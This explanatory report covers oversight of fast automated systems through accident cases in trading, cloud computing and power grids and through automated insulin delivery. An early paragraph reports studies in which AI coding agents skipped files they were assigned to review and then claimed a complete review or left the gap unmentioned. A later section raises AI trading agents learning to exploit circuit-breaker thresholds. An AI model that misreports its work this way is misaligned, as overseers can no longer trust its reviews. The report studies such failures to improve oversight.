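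Some experimental evidence supports asking people to think before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people using designs of this kind relied less on wrong advice than people who received simple explanations. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Staff are therefore likely to look for ways around such a step, and a fast control loop may not leave enough time for it.

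Software could also look for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. In the coding study, time spent was a better guide to missed defects than eye movements or heart measurements, which did not reliably identify them. Time without typing was also a better guide, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. Participants rated their own checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect, but their confidence scores did not help identify misses. An operator could send a decision to a second person when a review is much shorter than that reviewer's usual time, although a reviewer who knows the rule could get around it by waiting.

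The second reviewer could be another AI system, which does not get tired but can skip work and miss errors as people do. In the studies that Wang and colleagues collected, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs, and in most of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. When researchers planted faults in agents' tools, the agents reported the fault in 91 percent of trials if the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59 percent if it returned a plausible wrong value. A thermometer stuck at 22 °C gives a plausible wrong value, so an AI reviewer would need a second thermometer to check it against.

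## What do failures in trading, cloud computing and power grids show?

Official accident reports show how warnings, rules and people work together when a fault spreads through a real system. Experiments can measure how often people miss an error, but they rarely capture this interaction. The best-documented cases come from stock markets, a cloud provider and power grids. Nearly all of these failures involved conventional automation that followed fixed instructions rather than learned models, so they are better evidence about overseeing fast automated systems than about AI.

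### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of US share volume. Its router split each customer's order into small orders and sent them to exchanges until the whole order was filled. This was a closed loop, because each completed trade changed the count that determined whether the router sent another order.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the router lost that count. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. On the eighth server, that switch started the old function,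 which kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

At 8:01 am, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. By the SEC's (2013) count, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million in the 45 minutes after the opening. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

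Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came after detection. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. One attempted repair made the problem worse because it removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

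A hard rule could have stopped the router much sooner. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. If it traded at an even pace, that was about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router after about a second. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

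Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but didn't check whether others could send wrong orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight, and some of them worked. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

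The trader did check the size of the sale, but a price feed was down, so the software replaced the missing price of $7,684.40 with −1 and multiplied it by 58 million units. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose the override. One warning should have shown the basket's total value but showed only that market data was missing. A final confirmation box then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

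The automatic controls removed most of the basket in stages.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks on large single orders | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A limit on the rate of messages caused most of the suspensions. The algorithm also divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which acted as an unintended rate limit. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

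The staff who monitored trading did not stop it. The usual team had handed over its duties six minutes before the error because of staff leave. Within seconds the system produced 284 alerts about large orders, but the replacement team didn't escalate them. When the market fell, that team phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

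The trader noticed the error at 09:07, when a separate risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly, instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. This check worked because it used another source of information and the trader knew roughly what number to expect.

A hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had operated under one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended an order when the share price moved too far. The bank raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. A temporary change to a hard rule should therefore have an expiry date.

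### The market access rule and the kill function

Both firms had a legal duty to prevent such errors. The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

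The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when its router failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, but the assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

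European Union rules in force since January 2018 also require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The firms must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU. Citigroup's case shows that a fast alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) cites a breach of the regulator's own rule on algorithmic trading, and the two British regulators fined the bank a total of about £62 million.

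A kill function cannot undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after five minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought and would have had to sell them in a disturbed market. A limit that blocks an order before it executes is therefore preferable, with the kill function as a backup for errors the limit does not cover.

### Trading pauses in 2010 and 2016

When many firms react to one another, stopping one firm's orders may not be enough, so exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone. One pause seemed to work very well in the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, but China withdrew its new circuit breaker after four trading days in 2016.

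The official US report on the flash crash describes an investment firm that used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Every minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

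The loop is easy to calculate in a simplified form. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V₀ the volume unrelated to it, and m the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within that minute. Then

s(t+1) = 0.09·[V₀ + m·s(t)].

The gain of this loop is 0.09m. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and the program's selling rate settles at about 1.8 times what it would be without the feedback. If m exceeds about 11, the gain is above 1 and the selling keeps accelerating even though the outside volume is constant.

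Futures prices fell by more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm the exchange's software detected the danger of a further sudden drop and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover. The program sold less than half of its contracts while prices were falling and kept selling during the recovery, so it is unclear how much of the crash it caused.

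The pause also covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, some for as little as a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. This led US regulators to introduce limits for individual shares too.

China's circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 percent. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5 percent in the early afternoon. The decline reached 7 percent less than ten minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

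One explanation is the magnet effect, in which a known threshold attracts prices. Someone who plans to sell this week and expects the market to close after a 7 percent fall has a reason to sell when it has fallen 5 percent, and these sales bring the closure nearer. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that this can happen in a model with rational investors, where a circuit breaker also makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

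The evidence from China is consistent with a magnet effect but doesn't prove one. Two days are a tiny sample, and investors had other reasons to sell, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The same index had fallen by more than 7 percent on several days in 2015, when there was no circuit breaker. The best evidence for the effect is how fast the index fell after each pause, although bad news during the pause could also have caused this.

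Experience in the United States suggests that known thresholds are not always harmful. In March 2020, a 7 percent fall in share prices stopped US trading for 15 minutes on four different days, but prices did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days. The gap between the two thresholds was six percentage points, compared with only two in China, and reaching the second US threshold would have caused only another 15-minute pause. A known threshold is probably most dangerous when it is close and stops people from trading for a long time.

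This could also affect control agents. If the agents in four server rooms learn that the building stops supplying chilled water when the tank is 20 percent full, each has a reason to take more water at 25 percent. A designer can reduce this incentive by guaranteeing every room a minimum supply after the cut-off.

### Regulators and AI trading agents

AI trading agents might learn to anticipate such thresholds, or react to the same news in the same way. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in April that it was testing for herding, and rejected the claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Sarah Breeden, one of the bank's deputy governors, explained in *Agents of change* (2026) that the bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements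 to simulate markets and find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. So far these are only options for research. A market-wide switch would need careful design because it could remove buyers as well as sellers, and agents could learn its threshold. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action by an agent, which is clearly right for systems as fast as Knight's router.

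The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, held a forum on autonomous trading agents on 28 October 2026. The agenda included which existing requirements apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) noted that it announced no regulatory decision. The agency's chairman promised a "grounded" approach and asked companies for their views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

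Regulators may still have some time. Breeden cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, human traders said agentic traders were "a long way off", partly because of the risk of rogue agents (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in saying so, though, and Breeden warned that the situation could change quickly.

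### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A cloud provider's automation has to repair faults while customers keep using the system, because the provider can't close for the day as a stock exchange can. On 19 and 20 October 2025, automated repairs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) helped turn one fault into an outage of more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail how this happened.

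DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. One program regularly checks the capacity of DynamoDB's machines and writes a plan that lists which addresses to use. Three copies of another program put the plans into effect. Two of those copies interfered with each other:

1. The slow copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays.
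2. The fast copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The slow copy finally applied its old plan, overwriting the new one. Its earlier check was out of date.
4. The fast copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all of DynamoDB's addresses disappeared.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that occurs only when events happen in a particular order. The fault also stopped the software from applying any later plan, so people had to repair it. They identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but by then the fault had spread.

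| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses; the system that manages physical servers starts to recover but becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting selected machines |
| 5:28 am | The server manager has recovered; a backlog of network settings builds up |
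| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers, which distribute customers' traffic |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 2:09 pm | They switch it back on |
| 2:20 pm | The outage ends |

The server manager became overloaded because it had to renew contact with a huge number of machines at once. If it could renew 100 contacts a minute and each request expired after ten minutes, most requests in a queue of 5,000 would expire before their turn, return to the queue and expire again. The system would be fully busy but make no progress. The expired requests kept adding work, whereas a waiting car in the Waymo blackout sent no new requests. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures before they limited the incoming work.

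The next failure came from a safety mechanism. AWS was putting new servers into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks even when the underlying equipment was sound. The results alternated between failure and success, so the load balancers repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. This overloaded and delayed the checking system, which triggered automatic failover. Failover normally moves traffic away from a broken data-centre zone, but here it removed working capacity that customers needed. AWS switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service and resolved the connection errors.

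AWS then planned a "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Suppose a load balancer has 30 machines in each of three zones and needs 50 to handle its traffic. If false alarms remove two zones, only 30 machines remain and the service fails. A limit of one zone at a time leaves 60, which is enough.

The limit does harm when the alarms are correct. If two zones have failed, 30 of the remaining 60 machines are broken, and about half of the requests sent to those 60 will fail. The limit is still sensible because a sudden report that most of a system has broken may come from a faulty checker, and engineers need time to find out. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to restrict incoming work according to queue length.

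A smaller failure in the same outage shows the danger of wrong values that look plausible. AWS's customer support site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass its account system if that system did not respond. But the account system returned invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarms at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, failed without its operators noticing. When a power line fails, its electricity flows through other lines. The extra current heats those lines and makes them sag. If one touches a tree, it disconnects too and adds to the load on the rest.

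The joint US–Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm. The screens did not show the failure, and the operators assumed that the grid was fine because they saw no alarms. Engineers later traced the fault to a race condition, like the one at AWS. Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three major lines disconnected after touching trees. Neighbouring companies phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their screens, much as people in the complacency experiments trusted reliable automation.

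A regional organisation should have provided a second check with software that estimates the state of the whole grid, but an analyst had switched off the software's automatic updates to correct a problem and forgotten to turn them back on. The main warning system and its backup therefore failed on the same afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

FirstEnergy's operators recognised the computer problem at about 3:42 pm. The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in the next 24 minutes could have prevented the blackout, but the operators did not do so. At 4:06 pm another major line disconnected, this time because its automatic protection treated the heavy load as a short circuit. Lines and power stations then shut down across eight US states and Ontario, cutting power to around 50 million people. The cascade ended after about seven minutes, when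 the grid had split into separate parts.

A simple remedy for silent alarm failures is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm system sends every minute while it works. If the signal stops, a separate device sounds an alarm. A heartbeat would have shown the operators that their alarm system had failed, but it could not have made them disconnect Cleveland's customers.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

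In Spain and Portugal, the final cascade happened too fast for a person to act. Rising voltage caused it. Grid operators control voltage through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Some Spanish power stations were absorbing it, so when high voltage made them disconnect, the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

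ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence to the second.

| Time | Event | Total generation lost in these events |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Disconnections in Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Disconnections in Badajoz | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Disconnections in five provinces | 2,010 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
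| 12:33:21 | The main power lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

The first significant voltage swings had appeared two hours earlier, at 10:30. Operators later controlled oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. They could counter high voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these when the voltage was low and could only reconnect them manually. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said manual operation was too slow for such events.

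The automatic defences did not help much either. When a grid loses generation, its defence system cuts off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This system worked as designed in both countries but could not stop a cascade caused by excess voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow through power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Individual power stations also had hard rules for disconnecting at high voltage to protect their equipment. Spain allowed the grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, whereas Portugal's limit was 420. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left almost no margin between normal operation and shutdown. Some protection settings differed from the official requirements.

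The expert panel and Spain's grid operator emphasise different failures. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the rapid voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide. The panel agreed that conventional power stations had not controlled the voltage effectively, and found that many renewable ones did not respond to voltage changes at all. But it also criticised the manual reactors, and pv magazine reports that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what power stations supplied. Slow equipment and poor generator performance may both have been necessary for the blackout.

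ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, rather than to a lack of inertia, which was a popular explanation. It recommends better voltage control and monitoring. Inertia is the resistance to sudden changes that heavy rotating generators provide. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

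The disconnection from France did limit the damage. Apart from a brief disturbance in southern France, the rest of Europe's grid kept working normally. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

### The cases compared

| Case | Loop | First sign | Warnings and rules | What stopped it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Completed trades should stop further orders, but the count was missing | Emails at 8:01 am | Unread emails; limits not connected to the router | Staff stopped the router | 45 minutes of trading |
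| Citigroup, 2022 | Sales moved prices, which could suspend further sales | Pop-up at 08:56 | 711 warnings; hard blocks on single orders | Trader cancelled | 14 minutes |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Selling raised volume, which sped up selling | Sharp fall from 2:41 pm | Automatic pause in futures | Five-second pause, for futures only | About 4.5 minutes |
| China, 2016 | Falling prices may have encouraged sales before closure | 5% fall | Pause at 5%, closure at 7% | Closure each day; regulators then suspended the rule | Four trading days |
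| AWS, 2025 | Failed checks removed capacity and overloaded the checker | Connection errors at 11:48 pm | Outdated plan check; automatic failover | Engineers limited work and disabled failover | 14.5 hours |
| North America, 2003 | Failed lines overloaded others | Alarms lost after 2:14 pm | Silent alarm failure; automatic line protection | Grid split into parts | Nearly 2 hours, then 7 minutes |
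| Iberia, 2025 | High voltage disconnected generators, which raised voltage | Voltage swings from 10:30 am | Manual reactors; automatic disconnection of customers | Lines to France disconnected, after most of the damage | 24 seconds from the first major loss |

Hard rules limited the damage at Citigroup and could have limited it at Knight. But at AWS and in both power grids, automatic protection also helped the failure spread, because each rule protected one part of the system regardless of the effect on the rest. More rules of this kind could make a connected system less safe. Before installing one, a designer should ask what would happen if it took effect in every part at once.

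Several of the human interventions also did harm. Knight's technicians activated the faulty code on seven more servers, and Spain's operators raised the voltage while calming the oscillations. The most useful human actions, such as cancelling the orders at Citigroup or limiting incoming work at AWS, reduced activity. Reducing activity is a good default for someone who does not yet know the cause, provided the system is safe when it slows down, which a power grid often isn't.

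### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a biased sample because they exclude most of the cascades that oversight prevented. Suppose traders at many banks enter 1,000 seriously mistaken orders in a year and hard blocks stop 998 of them. The public would probably read about only the other two. Hard blocks would have worked 99.8 percent of the time, but someone who studied only those two cases might conclude that they never work. The public knows about the $248 billion that Citigroup's hard blocks stopped only because another part of the same basket reached the market.

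Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's staff may have received messages like the 97 emails on many ordinary days, even though those emails stand out in a report about the accident. Without knowing how often similar emails arrived on days when nothing went wrong, a reader can't tell whether stopping the router at 8:01 would have been an obvious decision or an overreaction.

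Some claims about what would have prevented an accident are stronger than others. A $4 billion limit would certainly have blocked a $444 billion basket if the software had applied it correctly. The SEC's suggestion that Knight could have prevented its losses by monitoring the emails is less certain, because someone would also have had to understand them and act within 89 minutes.

People who investigate a failure may have a stake in the findings. AWS investigated its own outage, and the Iberian panel included representatives of the affected grid operators, although experts from unaffected ones led it. Knight and Citigroup settled with their regulators, so no court tested the findings against them. These reports are still the best public accounts, but they can't be used to measure how often oversight succeeds. To measure that, an operator would have to count every dangerous command, including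 those that a rule blocked or someone cancelled before anything happened.

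## How well does layered oversight work in automated insulin delivery?

Researchers have tested automated insulin delivery in randomised trials, so the evidence about this closed loop goes beyond accident reports. The systems combine hard rules, a fallback, alarms and human oversight by the patient. Most use conventional control based on a model of the body, not language models.

### A loop that cannot take back a dose

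In type 1 diabetes, the body destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin raises blood glucose and can make the blood dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis), while too much lowers blood glucose and can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. The usual target range for blood glucose is 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

An automated system shares the work between three devices and the user:

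1. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. An algorithm forecasts glucose and calculates a dose.
3. A pump delivers the insulin under the skin.
4. The user tells the system about meals, estimates their carbohydrate content and can intervene at any time.

FlorenceM, a system from the University of Cambridge, recalculates insulin delivery every ten minutes and aims for a glucose level of about 5.8 mmol/L. Two trial protocols describe its safety rules, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) and one for a six-month trial with children and adolescents (Musolino, Allen and colleagues, 2019).

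The main difficulty is that insulin acts slowly and only lowers glucose. According to Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks after roughly 90 minutes and may last up to eight hours. A simple curve with that shape gives the share of a dose's effect that is still to come after t minutes:

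(1 + t/90)·e^(−t/90).

After 30 minutes, 96 percent of the effect is still to come. After eight hours, 3 percent is.

Suppose a pump gives 2 units too much insulin to someone whose glucose is 7.0 mmol/L and who doesn't eat. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, so the excess would bring it down to 2.0 mmol/L. The pump normally delivers 1 unit an hour to balance the glucose that the liver releases, so a two-hour pause withholds as much insulin as the excess. But insulin acts slowly, so withholding it takes time to have an effect, and the pause helps less the later it starts.

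| When the pump pauses | Glucose at that moment | Lowest glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 minutes | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| After 2 hours | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| When glucose reaches 4.3, after 2 hours 43 minutes | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Never | | 2.0 |

A rule that pauses insulin only when glucose reaches 4.3 mmol/L prevents the worst outcome here but still lets glucose fall below the target range. As with the server room's temperature limit, it is too late to act safely once the reading looks alarming. The person can also eat sugar, which raises glucose much faster than a pause does. Some experimental systems have a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

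### The layers in the Cambridge trials

| Layer | Setting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | A maximum infusion rate | A long run of excessive doses just below the limit |
| Suspension by the algorithm | Insulin stops at 4.3 mmol/L or below, or when glucose falls rapidly | A low that the sensor doesn't register |
| Suspension by the pump | Insulin stops at 3.9 mmol/L or below at first; the setting can later range from 2.8 to 5.0 | The same sensor errors |
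| Fallback | A preset dose starts within 30 minutes of losing sensor data | Data that arrive but are wrong |
| Finger-stick check | The user tests a drop of blood before breakfast and the evening meal | Errors of up to 3.0 mmol/L, and larger ones between checks |
| Alarms | Warnings of low and high glucose, which users can adjust | Anything the user sleeps through or ignores |

The fallback is a moderate dose because a person can't safely receive either the maximum dose or no insulin for long. A server room, by contrast, can run its fans at full speed when the agent fails. Blauw and colleagues suggest switching to such a fallback after 10 to 20 minutes without usable sensor data.

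In earlier systems, when the algorithm lost its connection to the pump, the pump went back to its preset dose, even if glucose was low. In FlorenceM, the pump receives the sensor's signal directly and can suspend insulin itself, even if the phone that runs the algorithm is out of range. The algorithm's suspension and the pump's therefore don't depend on each other's software, but both depend on the same sensor.

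In the 2017 protocol, users recalibrated the sensor after a finger-stick check only if the sensor read more than 3.0 mmol/L above the blood test. The 2019 protocol also had them recalibrate if it read more than 3.0 mmol/L below. The 2017 rule guarded against low blood glucose that the sensor missed, but it would have left a sensor that read far too low uncorrected.

### Time in range and severe lows

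Automated delivery clearly improves glucose control. Bally and colleagues list five randomised comparisons carried out in people's homes over one to twelve weeks. In each, the automated system increased time in the target range by 10 to 19 percentage points. In the longest, adults were in range 68 percent of the time with the automated system, compared with 57 percent in the control period, a gain of about 2.6 hours a day.

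The trial that Bally and colleagues had planned reached a similar result. Martin Tauschmann and colleagues reported in 2018 that its 46 participants using the automated system spent 65 percent of their time in the target glucose range, compared with 54 percent for the 40 using a pump and sensor without automation. In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues found a difference of 11 percentage points in a six-month trial of a different system with 168 participants.

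Severe low glucose, meaning a low that requires another person's help, is much harder to study because it is rare. Neither of these two trials recorded a case in either group. But together they include only about 67 person-years with an automated system, so the true rate could be as high as 4.5 per 100 person-years, with 95 percent confidence. Bally and colleagues chose the size of their trial to detect a change in time in range, not severe lows.

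The trials also left out many of the people most at risk. The 2017 protocol excluded anyone who had had an episode of severely low glucose in the previous six months, and adults who had trouble sensing low glucose. Both protocols required participants to live with someone trained to give glucagon, which ruled out people who lived alone. That person, often a relative, was the last layer of protection.

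Beate Karges and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group in ordinary care, using registry records of 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 who all used a pump and a sensor.

| | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Ketoacidosis per 100 person-years | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The difference in severe lows could be due to chance, but the difference in ketoacidosis is too large for chance to explain. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A plausible explanation for the extra ketoacidosis is that people who trust an automated system take longer to notice a blocked or leaking tube. A system can improve average glucose while making a rare emergency more common, and time in range would not show this.

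These results are for whole systems. In the 2017 protocol, the control group had to leave the pump's suspension feature off, so the automated group gained both an algorithm and a safety rule. The 2019 protocol compared the system with usual pump care, which for some participants didn't include a continuous sensor. To measure what oversight contributes, researchers would have to give everyone the same algorithm and vary only one layer, such as the finger-stick rule.

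Among the layers, suspension has the best evidence of working on its own when the sensor is accurate. Bally and colleagues cite a 2013 trial led by Richard Bergenstal, in which stopping insulin at a preset threshold reduced low glucose in people whose pumps had no other automation.

### A sensor that reads too low

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show glucose as lower than it was. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the recall its most serious rating. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

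The company traced the fault to one production line. When the recall was announced, MedTech Dive reported that it covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, where only 57 of the 736 severe events then known, and none of the deaths, had occurred. These are counts of reports, so they don't measure how often a faulty sensor led to harm.

The harm the FDA describes comes from people's own decisions. Someone who believes a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. In the notice, the FDA mentions connected insulin-delivery devices mainly to explain where their users can find the sensor's serial number, and it doesn't attribute any injury or death to an automated pump. Some of the people harmed may have used one, but the public records don't show whether they did.

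An automated pump could still make the same kind of mistake. A falsely low reading would make the algorithm reduce the dose, and the rule that suspends insulin at 4.3 mmol/L would then stop delivery while the person's true glucose was normal or high. The table shows the effect of a constant sensor error.

| Sensor error | True glucose when the sensor shows the 5.8 target | True glucose when insulin stops | 2017 check | 2019 check |
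|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 too low | 8.6 | 7.1 | No action | No action |
| 5.0 too low | 10.8 | 9.3 | No action | Recalibrate |
| 2.0 too high | 3.8 | 2.3 | No action | No action |

In the second row, the system works as designed and holds the person above the target range. The sensor's log would show nearly perfect control, as the server room's temperature log did while its filters clogged. The dose limit has no effect because the dose is too small. The fallback never starts because the data keep arriving, and the high-glucose alarm doesn't sound. Only a blood test or the person's symptoms can expose the error. In its notice, the FDA therefore tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match how they feel.

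The third row shows why designers accept this weakness. A sensor that reads too high can lead the pump to keep giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already low, and a person who passes out can't correct the mistake. Someone with high glucose usually has hours to act. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, with two reported injuries, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024).

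Stricter finger-stick rules would catch smaller errors but could add new ones. Finger-stick tests are inaccurate too, and Blauw and colleagues warn that recalibrating a sensor that is already acceptably accurate can make it worse. They recommend a second or even third blood test when the first disagrees with the sensor, and using software that discards an outlier.

A second sensor would help more, because it would add a measurement that doesn't depend on the user. If the two sensors differed by 5 mmol/L, the system could prompt the user for a blood test immediately, instead of waiting for the next meal. Blauw and colleagues found no agreement on whether the extra safety justifies the burden of wearing two. Averaging two sensors' readings reduces large errors but can mix a bad reading into a good one. Two sensors from the same faulty production line might also give the same wrong reading.

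### Safety stops that cause harm

A false alarm can also make a pump stop insulin. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that can falsely detect a blockage in the insulin flow. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. By 28 October, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

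The rule makes sense for a real blockage, since the pump can't deliver insulin through a blocked tube. When the alarm is false, the rule causes the insulin shortage, and someone who may be asleep has to respond each time it recurs. Requiring a human restart is a good default for an ordering agent, which can safely wait, but a much worse one for a pump, because a delay in insulin does harm.

Even a fault in the parts that warn the user can stop treatment. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes faulty speaker wiring in some Tandem t:slim X2 pumps that can make the pump malfunction and stop delivering insulin, and it lists 59 reported injuries. Separately, an FDA notice links four serious injuries to Mobi pump software that could wrongly detect a motor failure.

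Returning from a fallback can also be risky. A 2025 FDA record describes a defect in Tandem's Control-IQ+ software, which adjusts insulin automatically. If glucose was above about 14.2 mmol/L at the start or end of a gap in the sensor data, the software estimated the trend across the gap incorrectly and could give too much or too little insulin. Testing only whether the pump works with missing data would miss this defect, because the error could also appear when the data came back.

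### Alarms that people will answer

Blauw and colleagues point out that an alarm reduces risk only if the system detects the fault, the person notices the alarm, and the person responds correctly. If these three steps succeed 90, 80 and 80 percent of the time, respectively, the alarm prevents harm in only about 58 percent of cases. More alarms can make this worse, because people who hear many false or unimportant ones start to ignore them.

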